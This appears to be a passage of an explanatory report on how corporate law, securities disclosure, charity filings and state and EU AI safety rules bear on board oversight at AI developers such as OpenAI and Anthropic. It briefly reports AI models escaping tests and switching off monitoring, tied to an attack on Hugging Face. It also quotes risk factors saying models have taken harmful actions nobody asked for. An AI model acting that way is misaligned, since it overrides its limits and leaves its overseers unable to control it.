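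Such suits still rarely succeed. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they were careless or ineffective. Because the claim belongs to the company, a shareholder must usually first persuade a judge that most of the current directors could not consider it fairly. Shareholders also need internal records to make their case, and Delaware's 2025 amendments limit what they can demand mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If the suit succeeds, the money goes to the company, not to people the model harmed.

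The directors won the case closest to an AI accident. Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its product to reach as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders sued, complaining that the board had not once discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack became public. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. It found the oversight poor, but the board had assigned the subject to committees, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke the law. Judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, as opposed to illegal conduct.

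That reasoning probably protects OpenAI's directors in the case of the Hugging Face attack. They had a safety committee with an informed chair, which Boeing lacked. A plaintiff would need evidence that warnings reached the committee and that its members knowingly did nothing, and the public record contains none. The next incident would be harder to defend, because directors now know that models can escape from tests and that monitoring can be switched off. New AI laws also help plaintiffs by turning some safety failures into legal violations. Meta's shareholders relied on an alleged legal violation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when they accused directors of letting the company breach a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The directors settled for $190 million in 2025, just after the trial opened.

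In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that executives also have this duty, and must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's senior safety staff could therefore face a claim if they knew of a serious danger and kept it from the board.

A public-benefit purpose has a limited effect on directors' liability for failing to monitor risks. Anthropic's charter commits it to develop AI responsibly, which makes it easier to argue that safety is central to the company. Its directors also can't defend themselves by saying they had to put shareholders first. But a board that learns of a risk and weighs it badly is less exposed to liability than one that never looked. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute does not treat a failure to balance interests properly as bad faith if the directors had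 no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. A monitoring claim also still belongs to the company and its shareholders. The 2% or $2 million ownership threshold applies to suits over balancing, so a holder of a few Anthropic shares could probably bring a monitoring claim, although the company might argue that it was really a balancing claim.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent makes a bigger difference because the SSC's members owe their duties to the Foundation and its mission. The attorneys general can enforce those duties without owning shares or proving that investors lost money. In an investigation such as California's into the attack, they could also obtain the committee's records, which would answer most of the open questions about June and July. At Anthropic, shareholders would have to bring the monitoring claim, and the founders and large investors who own most of the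 stock would lose money if a suit made the company release its models more slowly.

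## What companies must disclose about control and conflicts

Musk's lawyers could question OpenAI's directors under oath, but few companies go through such a trial. Without one, the public depends on documents that the law requires companies to write for investors, tax inspectors, shareholders or safety regulators.

### What investors receive

A company that sells shares to the American public files a prospectus with the SEC and then reports every year. Under Item 404 of Regulation S-K, it must describe any deal above $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. Insiders are directors, senior executives, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the close relatives of any of these. Its first prospectus must cover deals from three financial years and any still under discussion. The company must also describe how it approves such deals and identify any that did not go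 through that process.

The rule misses some conflicts at AI developers. An interest does not count if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, or if insiders together own less than 10% of that company. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to describe its agreements with Helion, because Altman owns almost a third of Helion. It could probably omit its Cerebras contract, although both Altman and Adam D'Angelo of the safety committee own Cerebras shares.

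The 5% test counts only voting shares. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are non-voting, so their contracts with the company probably fall outside Item 404. Another SEC rule closes most of that gap by requiring a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends.

Companies must also name the directors they consider independent and describe the relationships the board weighed in making that decision, which is why SpaceX's prospectus discusses Donald Harrison's job at Google. A controlled company must state which independence exemptions it uses.

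A listed company must announce a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board without explanation before the company was listed, so the rule did not apply. If a director resigned over a model release today, Anthropic would have to disclose the dispute. This rule may help outsiders follow an argument about safety more than any other securities rule, but it doesn't help if the director keeps the reason private.

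### Anthropic before and after October 26, 2026

Anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware company's charter from the state. In early October, loops used Anthropic's charter to work out its seat rules, but the trust agreement, the voting agreement and the investors' rights agreement were all private. On October 22, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called the Trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits, which Rijo (2026) catalogued in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

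| Item | Public before the filing | Added by the filing and its amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share classes | The Trust's Class T, from the charter; the founder share, from press reports on a confidential draft | All five classes, with their votes and economic rights |
| Seat rules | Who elected each of the seven seats, and the chief executive's tie-break | Who elects them after the listing, and the extra approval for one Trust seat |
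| Supplier contracts | Press estimates, and totals in the suppliers' own accounts | Commitments of $900.9 billion, with the main suppliers named; five financing agreements, partly blacked out |
| Trust agreement | A summary by Anthropic's lawyers from 2023 | The agreement itself, and the founders' agreement |
| Insider deals | No list | Founders' and directors' shareholdings, their planned sales, two voting proxies, and the deals that Item 404 covers |

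The filing added least on share classes and board seats, because the charter and leaks had already revealed much of that. The main new fact about seats, reported in HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, is that the Trust needs consent from the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to remove the director in its shared seat as well as to appoint one.

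The trust agreement was the most important gap in public disclosure because it was the most likely place to find any procedure for dismantling the Trust. The Trust does not have to make public filings, so without a stock market listing Anthropic could have kept the agreement private indefinitely.

The filing also disclosed much more about supplier contracts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic's two biggest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, had previously appeared in those companies' filings only inside larger totals. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, on top of the $900.9 billion. The exhibits show that Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on equipment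 it leases from Broadcom. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period.

SEC rules let a company redact details that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial. Anthropic redacted chip prices and the revenue targets that Google can set as conditions on up to $30 billion of funding. A director deciding whether to delay a model would want to know how close the company was to missing such a target. Outsiders can now see that the targets exist, but not how much a delay might cost.

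The exhibits also show that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities, which give him extra Class A votes on top of his equal vote in the Founder LLC. Under the same exhibits, employees lose their Class E voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, so an engineer who left for a rival in protest over safety would lose any say in a vote on the Trust.

Mint reports that each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth $250 million at an assumed price of $74 a share. At the final price of $83, each founder's shares would have sold for about $280 million.

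### Risk factors and safety decisions

Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, beginning with a warning that its models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions nobody asked for. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company also warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense.

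An investor could lose money because Anthropic released a dangerous model or because it refused to release one. Securities law treats both as risks to the share price and does not require the company to explain how it would choose between them. Companies also have a reason to list many risks, because investors have a harder time suing over a danger they were warned about. Investors can learn from these disclosures what might go wrong, but very little about who would decide what to do.

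Anthropic's S-1 was a poor guide to the most visible safety decision that followed it. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely two days after its publication, thought it played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow its frontier development unless the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was modest, and Mowshowitz's reading may still hold for longer ones.

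The SEC's review does little to change this. The Legal 500 inferred the SEC staff's objections from Anthropic's earlier drafts, and the edits it singled out concerned boasts about growth and the definition of revenue measures. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends, so its letters to Anthropic should not appear before mid-December 2026.

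### A charity's tax return

The OpenAI Foundation has no investors, and its main regular disclosure is Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the Internal Revenue Service. A charity must give a copy to anyone who asks. The form lists the directors and the best-paid staff, with their pay, and the number of independent directors. The charity must also say whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but need not attach it. OpenAI's return for 2025 disclosed the value of the Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group.

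Schedule L of the form lists loans, grants and business deals between a charity and its insiders. A business deal generally appears if payments in the year exceed $100,000, and smaller ones sometimes do. But the schedule covers the charity's own dealings, and nearly all of OpenAI's contracts belong to the business, so an electricity agreement between OpenAI Group and Helion would not normally appear. Even a purchase from Helion by the Foundation itself might not appear, because the schedule uses the same 35% threshold as the charity tax rule and Altman's stake alone does not reach it.

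The return can also be filed long after a deal. A charity whose financial year ends in December can extend its filing deadline to the following November, so a deal made in January 2025 could go undisclosed for 22 months.

### The benefit report

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 of the General Corporation Law lists four things that the statement must contain:

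- the objectives that the board set;
- the standards that the board chose for measuring progress;
- facts about the company's success, judged by those standards;
- an assessment of whether it met the objectives.

The board therefore sets the standards, assesses the company against them and reports the result. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone check it, although a charter or bylaws can. The statement also need not cover conflicts of interest, directors' votes or disagreements. OpenAI Group became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its first statement is due by October 2027. Its agreements with the attorneys general separately require a public report every year.

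Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company promises to publish every year, goes further than Delaware requires. The report measures the company against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. It ends with a commentary by the Trust, where the trustees can disagree in public, which they otherwise have no place to do.

In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" and gives examples of progress, such as security specialists using Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws and health workers in Burkina Faso using it to spot a surge in pneumonia. These benefits are real, but they come from people using the product, so they do not conflict with selling more of it. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when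 the public benefit "becomes costly". The story, published by Boston 25 News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, also reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit. A list of the releases Anthropic has postponed, with the cost of each delay and who ordered it, would be much better evidence.

### Safety laws in California, New York and Europe

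Laws written for AI developers ask directly about safety, and most of the information goes to regulators.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
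| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine companies under the AI Act since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow the framework. The law does not specify those practices, so a developer could comply without giving its directors any role. Companies must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are not public.

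SB 53 also requires disclosure to the board. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a danger. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. This makes it harder for managers to keep a warning to themselves, but quarterly updates may come too late. If an OpenAI employee had used such a channel on June 27, 2026, when staff noticed suspicious activity in the cybersecurity tests, the directors might not have received the report until after the attack on Hugging Face.

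After amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Large developers must also file a statement with that office that identifies their owners.

The EU Code of Practice is the most specific about boards. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking the most serious risks. The Code suggests giving the oversight role to a board committee or another suitably independent body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee fit that description more easily than a council of Google DeepMind employees does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed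 the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still binds it. Signatories send their full documents to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

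The auditors will start work up to a month before they have standards to audit against, and companies might choose a firm before they know how demanding its job will be. Much also depends on who hires the auditor and reads the findings. US law requires the independent directors on a listed company's audit committee to appoint its financial auditor, so that executives cannot dismiss an accountant who finds a problem. A safety auditor who answered to the chief executive would lack that protection. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would mainly risk embarrassment. However, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and that might include a company that made a false claim about an audit.

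### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential S-1. A confidential filing lets a company prepare for a listing without publishing its accounts or risk disclosures, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak. It added that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

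OpenAI had not made its S-1 public as of early December. It can keep the draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft a week before OpenAI's announcement and published its filing less than five months later.

| Unpublished at OpenAI | Would a public S-1 reveal it? |
| --- | --- |
| Members of OpenAI Group's audit, compensation and nominating committees | Yes |
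| OpenAI Group's full bylaws, known mainly from the Musk trial | Yes, as an exhibit |
| The size of the Foundation's warrant | Almost certainly |
| Deals with companies that insiders own | Those above $120,000, unless the 10% exception applies |
| The conflict-of-interest policy | At least a description of how directors review insider deals |
| The contract on the Foundation's access to staff and models | Probably, because the Foundation is a major shareholder |
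| The safety committee's quorum and voting rules | Not necessarily |
| The full WilmerHale report on Altman's dismissal | No |
| Papers on the rejected $500 million investment in Helion | No |
| Whether the safety committee had warnings before the Hugging Face attack | No |

If OpenAI listed its shares, its disclosures would resolve most of the questions about money but few of those about safety, partly because the prospectus covers the company selling the shares, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI could publish the committee's rules now, without waiting for the SEC.

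### How a shareholder can demand records

Under Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, any shareholder of a Delaware company, however small the holding, can ask for documents that the company does not publish. The shareholder sends a written demand under oath that states a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing by directors. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order it to comply. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing must show a credible basis for the suspicion but need not prove the wrongdoing.

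Before 2025, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and text messages when the formal records were thin. The amendments of March 2025 replaced that discretion with a list:

- the charter and bylaws;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials directors received for their decisions;
- minutes of shareholder meetings, messages to shareholders and annual accounts, each for the past three years;
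- certain agreements between the company and its shareholders;
- the questionnaires in which directors and officers report facts that bear on their independence.

A shareholder requesting company records must now describe the purpose of the request and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and each record must relate specifically to that purpose. A court can order additional records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that each one is essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. In 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, also restricted shareholders' access to emails and texts.

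The questionnaires are useful for investigating conflicts of interest because they show what a director told the company about outside holdings. The list of records shareholders can inspect is less useful for investigating safety. OpenAI staff's discussion of whether to stop the cybersecurity tests in June 2026 would probably count as internal messages, which a shareholder could rarely get. The shareholder could get the minutes, and if they didn't mention the warnings, that omission might support a claim that the board had no working system for hearing about danger. But directors who know this can have their lawyers put safety on every agenda, which would improve the minutes but might not improve oversight.

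Directors have their own right to inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have this right at the OpenAI Foundation but not at OpenAI Group, where the cybersecurity tests took place.
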